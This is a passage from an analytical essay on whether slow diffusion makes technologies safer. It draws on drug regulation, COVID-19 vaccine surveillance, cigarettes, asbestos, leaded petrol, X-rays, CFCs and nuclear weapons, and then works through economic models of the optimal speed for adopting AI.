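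The FDA has also begun to accept less evidence before approval and ask for more afterwards. The share of new drugs with at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Cancer drugs can win accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs later received a safety action, usually a new warning less serious than a boxed warning. Only two left the market for safety reasons. Patients with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept this risk.

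### The cost of delay

People also die when caution keeps a good drug from them. These deaths are hard to see because the victims appear to die of their disease. Tantibanchachai notes that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had caused most of the fall. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing new drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

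Part of the decline in new drugs probably had other causes, since the number also fell in Britain, which had weaker rules. Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, so his estimate depends on patients and doctors being able to judge whether a drug works. Thalidomide is a poor counterexample to Peltzman's argument, though, because Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law.

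William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and called the American delay the "drug lag". Of the drugs that reached both countries in the decade after 1962, about twice as many came to Britain first as to the United States. Another 77 were available only in Britain, compared with 21 only in the United States. Some of the drugs Americans lacked were valuable, particularly for heart disease and asthma. But American patients also avoided practolol, a beta blocker that went on sale in Britain in 1970. Some patients who took it developed severe damage to the eyes or the lining of the abdomen, often after long treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the tablets within a few years.

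HIV is the clearest case for approving drugs quickly. In the first large trial of the drug AZT, in 1986, 19 patients died in the placebo group and one in the treated group. The researchers stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after the application. Activists still thought the agency was too slow, and in October 1988 they blockaded its headquarters. The FDA then created faster routes to approval. In late 1995 and early 1996, it approved the first three protease inhibitors, the drugs that made combination treatment effective, in 42 to 97 days each. American AIDS deaths fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997, so thousands more people would probably have died if the drugs had been delayed by even six months.

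The HIV drugs had serious side effects, some of which doctors discovered only years later. For people close to death, the benefit far outweighed these risks, but the balance was less clear for people who felt well. In the Concorde trial, reported in 1994, starting AZT before symptoms appeared gave no lasting benefit over waiting. A reasonable compromise would have been to give the sickest patients quick access and run slower trials for everyone else.

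### COVID-19 vaccines and active surveillance

The first COVID-19 vaccines spread much faster than any of these drugs. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, and people around the world received more than 8 billion doses in the following year. The trials were unusually large. The Pfizer and BioNTech trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine, so it was likely to reveal a distinctive side effect that affected 1 person in 7,000. The most serious side effects were rarer than that in the population as a whole.

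In early 2021, European doctors began to see young, healthy people with blood clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The combination is so unusual that a few cases attracted attention, as with thalidomide. Doctors in Norway found five cases among about 130,000 people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that a link was likely, after 222 reports of unusual clots among about 34 million vaccinated people. Several countries then restricted the vaccine to older people, for whom COVID-19 was much more dangerous than the clots.

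The response also helped people who had already received the vaccine. Doctors learned to recognise the condition and treat it with antibodies instead of the usual blood thinner, heparin, and a smaller share of later patients died. Vaccination could not be reversed, but health services could reduce the harm and switch new recipients to other vaccines.

Alert doctors found the clots and reported individual cases. This is passive surveillance, and it misses a lot. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse drug reactions reach the FDA's voluntary system. In active surveillance, researchers search medical records for harm without waiting for reports. The American Vaccine Safety Datalink did this every week with the records of several large healthcare organisations. Nicola Klein and colleagues (2021) used it to compare illnesses in the three weeks after a dose with illnesses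 in people whose last dose was three to six weeks earlier. Among people aged 12 to 39, inflammation of the heart or its lining was about ten times as common in the first week after a dose as in the comparison group. Israeli doctors and American case reports had already provided evidence of the problem, but the comparison gave a much better estimate of the risk. Boys of 16 and 17 were worst affected, and about 1 in 10,000 of them developed heart inflammation after a second Pfizer dose. Most patients recovered quickly.

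A slower rollout would have meant fewer people vaccinated before the warnings, but many more deaths from COVID-19. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year. The estimate comes from a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the harm from the clots to outweigh the deaths prevented.

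### Whether monitoring can replace slow uptake

The vaccine harms were unusually easy to detect through monitoring. They appeared within days or weeks of a dose, health services knew who had received which vaccine and when, and regulators were already watching. Monitoring works less well when the side effect is a common illness. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2007) found that continuous checks of insurance-plan records would have revealed a clear excess of heart attacks among Vioxx users only after 34 months. This warning would have come well before the drug's withdrawal, but after millions of people had taken it.

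Better monitoring seems to have shortened some delays. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to order studies after approval and required it to build an active surveillance system. Doernberg and colleagues found that among drugs needing a safety action within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But across all drugs, the time to a first action showed no statistically significant change. The law may have sped up the discovery of harms that were already fairly easy to find.

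Monitoring can also raise false alarms. After reports of suicidal behaviour and other psychiatric problems, the FDA put boxed warnings on Chantix and Zyban, two drugs that help people to stop smoking. The agency removed the warnings after a trial of about 8,000 smokers found similar rates of serious psychiatric problems whether people took either drug, used nicotine patches or received a placebo (Racoosin, 2025). Because the drugs helped people to quit, the warnings may have led some smokers to avoid them and keep smoking, which was more dangerous.

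Side effects that take many years to appear are the hardest problem. From the 1940s, American doctors gave millions of pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer, seven of whose mothers had taken DES. Even perfect records could not have revealed the cancers before the daughters grew up, and a rollout slow enough to wait for them would have taken about twenty years. But a trial in 1953 had found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. If regulators had required proof that the drug worked, most of the mothers would never have taken it, even if nobody had foreseen the cancer.

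## Technologies that do not fit the pattern

Cigarettes spread through the United States about as slowly as household electricity, but they killed far more people. X-rays reached doctors around the world within months of their discovery and did far less damage than cigarettes. If slow diffusion were the main thing keeping people safe, cigarettes should have done less harm than X-rays.

Many of the best-documented counterexamples appear in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos and radiation. The agency asked specialists to work out when the first warnings came, how people used them and what harm the delay caused.

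### Cigarettes

Manufactured cigarettes accounted for only 1% of the tobacco Americans used in the early 1880s, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007). Automatic rolling machines then made them cheap. Average consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963, according to the CDC's yearly *Consumption Data*. It passed 10% of that peak in 1917 and 90% in 1958, about 41 years later. These figures measure the number of cigarettes smoked per adult, not the share of adults who smoked.

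The harm from cigarettes was slow to appear. Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, puts the latency of smoking deaths at about 25 years. In 1930, lung cancer killed only 4.9 of every 100,000 American men, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). With that lag, those deaths reflected the habits of 1905, when the average adult smoked 70 cigarettes a year. By 1930 the average was 1,485, so doctors were seeing the effects of about a twentieth of the smoking around them. The death rate reached 75.6 in 1990.

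Isaac Adler, who wrote the first book on lung cancer in 1912, mentioned tobacco as a possible cause but thought it too early to judge. In 1939, Franz Hermann Müller in Cologne produced the first controlled evidence. He compared 86 lung cancer patients with a similar number of people without cancer and found that the patients were far more likely to have smoked. English-speaking scientists rarely cited the German work until much later, which *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* attributes partly to the war. In 1950, researchers published five more studies that also linked smoking to lung cancer. By then, consumption per adult had reached 82% of its peak.

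Even then, slow diffusion had left plenty of time for a response, because most of the smoking was still to come. Yearly totals show that about 83% of the cigarettes Americans smoked from 1900 to 2004 were smoked after 1950. By Proctor's rule of thumb of one death per million cigarettes, those later cigarettes would account for about 28 million deaths.

The tobacco companies used much of that time to prevent one. In December 1953, soon after an experiment in which cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and planned a campaign to dispute the evidence. Their own researchers were already finding the same thing. That summer the American Tobacco Company had paid for secret animal tests, which found that the tobacco caused cancer, rather than the paper. The campaign seems to have worked. In 1960 only a third of American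 doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and 43% smoked regularly themselves. When the industry tested one of its films on audiences in 1973, the share of viewers who believed that smoking caused lung cancer fell from 75% to 57%.

The US Surgeon General's committee blamed smoking for lung cancer in 1964, and a ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971. Consumption per adult did not fall to half its peak until 1999. Addiction made smoking hard to quit even for people who believed the warnings. Proctor estimates that smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, and WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) puts the current toll at more than 7 million a year.

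It is unclear whether faster diffusion would have made this worse. Between 1900 and 1950, Americans smoked as much per adult as they would have in 15 years at the peak rate. If they had reached that rate within a few years of 1900, they would have smoked about three times as much before the 1950 studies. But the resulting lung cancer epidemic would have been unmistakable by about 1930, and the studies might have come twenty years sooner.

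### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from asbestos. In *Asbestos*, their chapter of the European collection, Gee and Greenberg date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The following year a London doctor saw an asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

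By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. This had much less effect than the fire insurers' wiring rules. Fire insurers had a reason to make the buildings they covered safer, but insurers that turned asbestos workers away no longer had a financial reason to protect them.

In 1930 two British officials, Merewether and Price, published the first proper health survey of asbestos workers. Two-thirds of those employed for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, while none of those employed for less than four years did. The government introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect builders and insulation workers, who often breathed more dust than factory workers.

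The cancers took longer to appear. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, but its directors tried to suppress the results. Prospect reports that the American company Johns-Manville also hid workers' health records from them. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after exposure, and a few months of exposure can cause it. South African researchers published 47 cases in 1960 and traced 45 of them to asbestos. Some of the victims had played on waste dumps as children.

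Asbestos factories became less dusty over time, which made the evidence of harm harder to use. When Doll found cancer among people who had worked in the conditions of the 1920s and 1930s, a company could reply that its workshops were much cleaner now. It would take another 20 to 40 years to show whether the cleaner workshops were safe, and by then they would be cleaner still. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Gradual improvement during slow diffusion protected later users of electricity and cars. Asbestos factories improved too, but companies could use each improvement as an excuse to keep selling the material.

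Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but European imports did not peak until the mid-1970s, and Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's report. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure, but the long latency of asbestos diseases makes it plausible that exposure after 1965 caused much of the harm.

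### Leaded petrol

Drivers adopted leaded petrol quickly, although it is sometimes grouped with cigarettes and asbestos as a hazard that crept up on people. Chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound improved engine performance, and it was on sale by 1923. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. The additive worked in existing cars and pumps, so drivers could switch without waiting to replace equipment. Total exposure grew more slowly because it depended on traffic, which increased about thirteenfold between 1921 and 1961.

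The danger to workers was immediately obvious. In 1924, men at plants making the lead additive for petrol became delirious, and 17 died. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a one-day government hearing in 1925 warned that exhaust fumes would also harm the public. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban.

Lead in the air mainly damaged children's developing brains. It lowered their intelligence slightly and affected their behaviour, so a doctor examining one child could not tell that lead was responsible. The industry also paid for much of the research. Its chief scientific spokesman, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the amounts of lead in ordinary people were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these amounts were far above natural levels. Adoption had been rapid and almost universal,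 so lead was everywhere by then and researchers could not easily find unexposed people to use as a control group.

American regulators began to phase out lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also issued rules on health grounds, and the industry fought them in court and lost, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that it took two years to get lead into petrol and sixty to get it out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

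| Technology | First mass use | First credible warning | Effective restriction | Estimated toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (United States) | 1910s | 1939 in Germany, 1950 in English | From 1971 | About 100 million deaths worldwide by 2000 |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1890s | 1898 | 1999 | 250,000–400,000 deaths in the EU, about 2000–2035 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1920s | 1925 | 1970s and 1980s | 68 million young children with toxic exposure |

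The last figure, from The Nation (2000), is the number of American children with too much lead in their bodies between 1927 and 1987, so it is not comparable with the deaths in the other rows.

### X-rays

Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895 and mailed a picture of the bones in his wife's hand to prominent scientists. Doctors could build the equipment from parts many laboratories already had. They adopted it so fast that injuries appeared almost at once, as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Radiation Biology and Biological Effects* (2011) notes. Thomas Edison reported eye injuries in March 1896, and by June experimenters were receiving warnings. *Health and Environmental Issues Linked to the Nuclear Fuel Chain*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group CCNR, counts 69 published cases of skin damage by 1897 and hundreds by 1902.

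Rapid adoption therefore led to rapid detection, but the response was still slow. In *Radiation*, Lambert describes how some doctors blamed the burns on static electricity or unusually sensitive patients. The physicist Elihu Thomson convinced himself that the beam caused the burns by holding his little finger in it over several days, which injured the finger badly. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904. In the same years William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use less radiation. He also proposed that shielding was good enough if a photographic plate outside the tube did not fog within seven minutes.

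Few people followed Rollins's advice. The first published safety rules came from the German Radiological Society in 1913 and were voluntary. There was no agreed unit for measuring exposure until 1928. By 1934, researchers had reports of more than 200 radiologists who had died of cancers probably caused by their work.

These deaths were terrible for a small profession, but the toll was much lower than for cigarettes or asbestos. Slow diffusion cannot explain the difference. The people operating the machines received the highest doses, and there were relatively few of them. Doctors could also reduce the dose with shielding and shorter exposures and still get the picture, so they could prevent much of the harm without giving up a very useful technology. If X-rays had been introduced more slowly, many patients would have gone without a diagnosis.

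Doctors noticed X-ray burns within months of Röntgen's discovery, but the burns also led people to misjudge the cancer risk. Most safety limits in the 1920s aimed to prevent visible injury, on the assumption that a dose too small to redden the skin was harmless. One proposal from 1925 would have allowed workers about 35 times today's yearly limit. In 1958, more than sixty years after Röntgen's discovery, the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart reported that X-raying pregnant women could cause leukaemia in their children. Doctors did not generally accept this until the 1970s. A later estimate attributed about 5% of childhood cancers to such X-rays, or about 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

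### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and solvents. Because a CFC leak hurt nobody nearby, doctors could not have discovered the danger to the ozone layer by studying users, no matter how many there were.

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from theory that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. This was mostly learning by waiting, since atmospheric chemistry could advance whether or not CFC use grew.

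The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries soon stopped most use of CFCs in spray cans, which made up 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Growth in other uses and other countries cancelled out the reduction. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals. Governments have since ended almost 99% of production and consumption.

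Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated what would have happened if governments had acted in 1975 with substitutes that were mostly available then. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the poles would have peaked about 30% lower. The ozone hole would still have formed, but it would have closed about 25 years sooner. The most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so by the first warning people had already released enough to make some damage inevitable.

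Slower growth in CFC use would have reduced the damage even if people had learned nothing in the extra time, because the damage depends on the total amount released. The delay between release and damage also gave countries time to agree a treaty before the worst losses. Willi and colleagues cite an American government estimate that the treaty will prevent about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the outcome more to luck than to good judgement. If nobody had studied the chemistry in the 1970s, the first warning would have been the ozone hole.

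### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Estimates of how many people the bombs killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. One government had adopted the technology, and it had built only a few bombs.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so by number of adopters, the weapons have spread more slowly than almost any other major technology. Adoption was more extensive by intensity of use, since the few states that had them held about 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s. The number of people at risk has never depended on the number of adopters either, because a nuclear war would destroy whole cities.

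Keeping the number of nuclear states low probably makes people safer, because fewer governments can start a nuclear war or lose control of a bomb. But this benefit differs from the one in the usual argument for slow diffusion, because it depends on restricting access permanently and would disappear if every state eventually acquired the weapons. Governments also can't learn from a series of small nuclear wars. By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war are compatible with a constant yearly risk of almost 4%.

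Radioactive fallout from weapons tests is closer to the pattern electricity followed. Scientists could measure it while the harm was still limited, and governments could stop it without giving up their weapons. In 1963, eighteen years after the first test, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to end tests in the atmosphere.

### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Speed of spread | Latency | Reversibility | Outcome |
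|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Slow, about 41 years | About 25 years | Low, because of addiction | Enormous toll, still growing |
| Asbestos | Slow to moderate, over several decades | 10–40 years | Low, because it stays in buildings | Hundreds of thousands of deaths in Europe |
| Leaded petrol | Fast, under 10 years | Gradual and hard to recognise | High for exposure, low for the damage | Tens of millions of children harmed or at risk |
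| X-rays | Very fast, within months | Days or weeks for burns, decades for cancer | High, because doctors can reduce the dose | Hundreds of early deaths, very large benefits |
| CFCs | Moderate, over about 40 years | Decades | Low, because the gases last so long | Ozone hole, but worst damage avoided |
| Nuclear weapons | Very slow, nine states in 81 years | None for the blast | Low, because the knowledge remains | Two cities destroyed, continuing risk of far worse |

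Speed of spread is a poor guide to the outcomes in this table. Latency is a better guide, since the harm from all three technologies in the top rows took years to appear or be recognised. But six cases cannot establish a general relationship, especially when people remember most of them because something went wrong.

*Late lessons* has the same weakness, because its 2001 volume contained only hazards that turned out to be real. It therefore could not answer critics who, in Cambridge Network's summary, regard the precautionary principle as a blunt instrument for killing off new technologies. The principle holds that governments may restrict a suspected hazard before the proof is complete. The European Environment Agency had looked for false alarms to include but found none convincing enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. For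 the sequel, the agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine. Many of the others were real risks or still in dispute. This is a useful reply to the critics, but deciding what counts as a false alarm takes judgement, and the count comes from a volume that argues for more precaution.

To estimate how often slow diffusion makes a difference, researchers would also need to study technologies that spread quickly and did little harm, which books about hazards rarely cover. Mobile phones may be an example. The 2013 volume included a warning about brain tumours, but a review for the World Health Organization found no link in 2024, after most of the world's population had been using mobile phones for years.

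Cigarettes and asbestos show that slow spread does not guarantee safety. X-rays and the COVID-19 vaccines show that it is not always necessary either, because both spread very fast and still did much more good than harm. These cases count against a general rule that slow diffusion makes technology safe, but not against the narrower claim that it helps when harm is visible early and people can correct it. House wiring met those conditions, at least for fire, while cigarettes and asbestos did not.

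Even cigarettes and asbestos spread slowly enough to leave decades in which a response could have saved most of the eventual victims. The European Environment Agency concluded from its case studies that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Political will can also weaken over time, because an industry that grows for decades has more money and jobs to defend. Yearly profit at Turner Brothers, an asbestos company, peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, ten years after Doll published the cancer findings that its directors had tried to suppress.

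## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

The histories of cigarettes, X-rays and house wiring show what happened when people adopted technologies at particular speeds, but not what the best speed would have been. Since 2023, several economists have tried to work out the best speed for technologies that might be dangerous, mostly with AI in mind. They disagree about whether society should slow down, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn about harm. People can hold off until a technology looks safe only if they can learn about its harms over time without using it.

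### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may also be harmful in a way nobody has seen yet. If it is, a "disaster" reveals this with a probability of about λ each year. After the disaster, every sector that still uses the new technology does damage, and with probability η a sector can never switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after teachers find that students learn less.

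An imaginary planner chooses when each sector switches to the new technology. The planner maximizes expected output minus damage and discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year. Damage in a sector is d times the quality of the new technology (d is δ in the paper), so a more capable technology does more harm if it is harmful at all. In the paper's main case, the damage is at least as large as the sector's output, so the planner would abandon the technology everywhere after a disaster if that were possible.

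Let μ be the planner's belief that the technology is harmful, given that no disaster has happened so far. It falls as quiet years pass:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

This is the logistic curve running downwards, so the odds μ/(1 − μ) are multiplied by e^(−λt) over t years. Suppose the planner starts with a 20% belief that the technology is harmful, and λ is 0.05, which means that harm takes 20 years on average to become apparent if the technology is harmful. The starting odds are 0.25. After 20 years with no sign of harm, they are 0.25 × e^(−1), or 0.092, and the belief is 0.092/1.092, or about 8%. The belief is still well above zero because a harmful technology would have a 37% chance of showing no sign of harm for that long.

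If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should adopt it in a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into its value today.

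If every sector could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero. The planner would then adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it was better than the old one. Learning by waiting therefore justifies delay only when adoption may be hard to undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman had already put numbers into the rule in a 2023 working paper, and the published version has the same parameters and results. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They got the 20% starting belief by doubling AI experts' median survey estimate of existential risk, about 10%, to allow for lesser misuses. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

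| Years without a disaster | Belief that the technology is harmful | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

*Calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's rule and parameters.*

With 2.6% growth, no sector should switch to the new technology for the first 18 years. Adoption then takes about another 18 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is ordinary by historical standards. The initial wait is long partly because the new technology is assumed to begin no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. If it began twice as productive, then under the same rule about a quarter of sectors would adopt immediately and all of them within about 23 years, instead of 43.

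### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Society should take longer to adopt the technology that improves faster, because a stuck sector goes on doing damage forever and the damage grows as the technology improves. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71, while one that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500. Waiting another year gives up only that year's extra output, so the planner with the faster technology should wait until a disaster looks much less likely. In the table, adoption of the faster technology is slightly ahead after 20 years because its advantage over the old one appears sooner, but it then falls behind.

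This result depends on the technology growing almost as fast as the planner discounts the future. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same rule gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so the paradox disappears.

The result also depends on damage growing with quality. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman kept the damage constant and found that faster growth then raises the best rate of adoption. The published paper adds that the same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage suits AI better, because a system that writes more convincingly can also produce more convincing disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse but is less convincing for accidents, because engineers often make a technology safer as they improve it, as they did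 with cars.

The model may also exaggerate how bad it is to be unable to give up a technology, because in its main version nobody ever makes a harmful technology safer. Americans could not have given up electricity by the 1940s, but they made it much safer afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

### What firms would do

Unregulated firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the social damage, so a harm of 4 counts as 2. Under the adoption rule, these firms would all have switched after about 31 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one, whereas the planner would complete the switch after 43 and 59 years.

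Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the most harmful use might come first. Taxing every use at the same rate would slow adoption without changing the order. A temporary ban on the most harmful uses could change it, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that some ban of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. The government would need to know roughly which uses are likely to be harmful, which Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable because the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

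Firms sometimes delay adopting a technology out of self-interest, without considering public safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that expects better AI next year and would find it expensive to replace whatever it installs now. Faster progress can make the company run small pilots and delay full deployment, even though AI has become more attractive overall. This incentive to wait would do little to slow the adoption of products that customers can replace cheaply.

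### When only use reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner's belief falls equally fast whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumed that learning comes from use, and reached a much less cautious conclusion.

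The model in Gans's January 2024 draft has two periods. In each, a planner chooses what share of possible users adopt the technology. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full adoption then also causes damage of d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out by the end of the first period equals the share of possible users who adopted it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

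Suppose first that adoption is reversible, and that everyone adopts in the first period. The expected payoff for that period is b − μd. If the technology proves harmful, everyone stops and the second period is worth nothing. If it is safe, which has a probability of 1 − μ, they carry on and gain b. With δ as the value today of one unit in the second period, the total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Adoption is worthwhile when this is positive. Moving the terms with μ to one side gives (1 + δ)b > μ(d + δb), so the condition is

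μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The draft's denominator, d − δb, does not follow from its payoff formula. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. The draft's formula gives 0.61, which is too high because the payoff is already −0.55 at a belief of 50%.

Without learning, the planner would adopt only if μ were below b/d, or 0.25, and would then adopt fully. The possibility of learning also makes adoption worthwhile for a mildly pessimistic planner. If μ is 0.35, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second, because society keeps using the technology only if it turns out to be safe.

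### Whether a small trial would do

Gans assumes that a trial with 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. That is far too pessimistic for many harms because, as the rule of three shows, a trial with a tiny share of a large market can reveal an immediate injury, even a fairly rare one.

Suppose a very small trial could reveal the harm with 95% probability. At a belief of 35%, the planner could run the trial in the first period and adopt fully in the second if the trial revealed no harm. The expected payoff would be about 0.54, compared with 0.19 for immediate full adoption. Clinical trials are worthwhile for much the same reason. Learning by use is a reason for some people to adopt the technology early, but not for everyone to do so unless small trials are uninformative.

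In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it on a limited scale, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing the expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and the regulator cannot see what each developer believes.

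Gans's best reply is that some harms appear only when many people change their behaviour. A trial in a few schools might show that chatbots make essays useless for assessment, but not how teaching would adapt if every student had a chatbot. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's article, gives misinformation and the replacement of workers as other examples. The chance of discovering such harms may depend on how widely people use the technology.

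But adoption is least likely to be reversible when a harm becomes visible only after most schools or employers use a technology, because they have probably reorganised around it by then, as Collingridge warned. The argument for fast adoption is strongest when finding the harm requires wide use and that use is easy to undo afterwards, and this combination may be rare.

### When adoption cannot be undone

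Gans also considers the opposite extreme, in which everyone who adopts in the first period has to keep using the technology in the second. Let x be the share who adopt at first, and suppose that everyone else will follow if no harm appears. From the payoffs in the draft, the total is then

(x + δ)(b − μd) + μδ(d − b) · x(1 − x)

The second part is the value of what society learns. It equals the chance of discovering harm (μx), times the share of people who have not yet adopted (1 − x), times the net loss that each of them avoids, discounted to the present. It is zero if nobody adopts, because there is nothing to learn from, and zero if everybody adopts, because there is nobody left to protect. The total is highest when

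x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2μδ(d − b)]

or at full adoption if this exceeds 1. A pessimistic planner must also compare the result with never adopting, which is worth zero. The draft overlooks this comparison, and so recommends some adoption up to a belief of about 33% in this example, when the payoffs justify it only up to about 29%.

| Belief that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
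|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts |
| 20% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | 69% adopt |
| 28% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | 42% adopt |
| 35% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | Nobody adopts |
| 45% | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts |

*First-period adoption with b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, calculated from Gans's payoffs.*

Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, because keeping some people out of danger until the evidence arrives becomes worthwhile. A mildly pessimistic planner still has a reason to let some people adopt, but only within a narrow range of beliefs.

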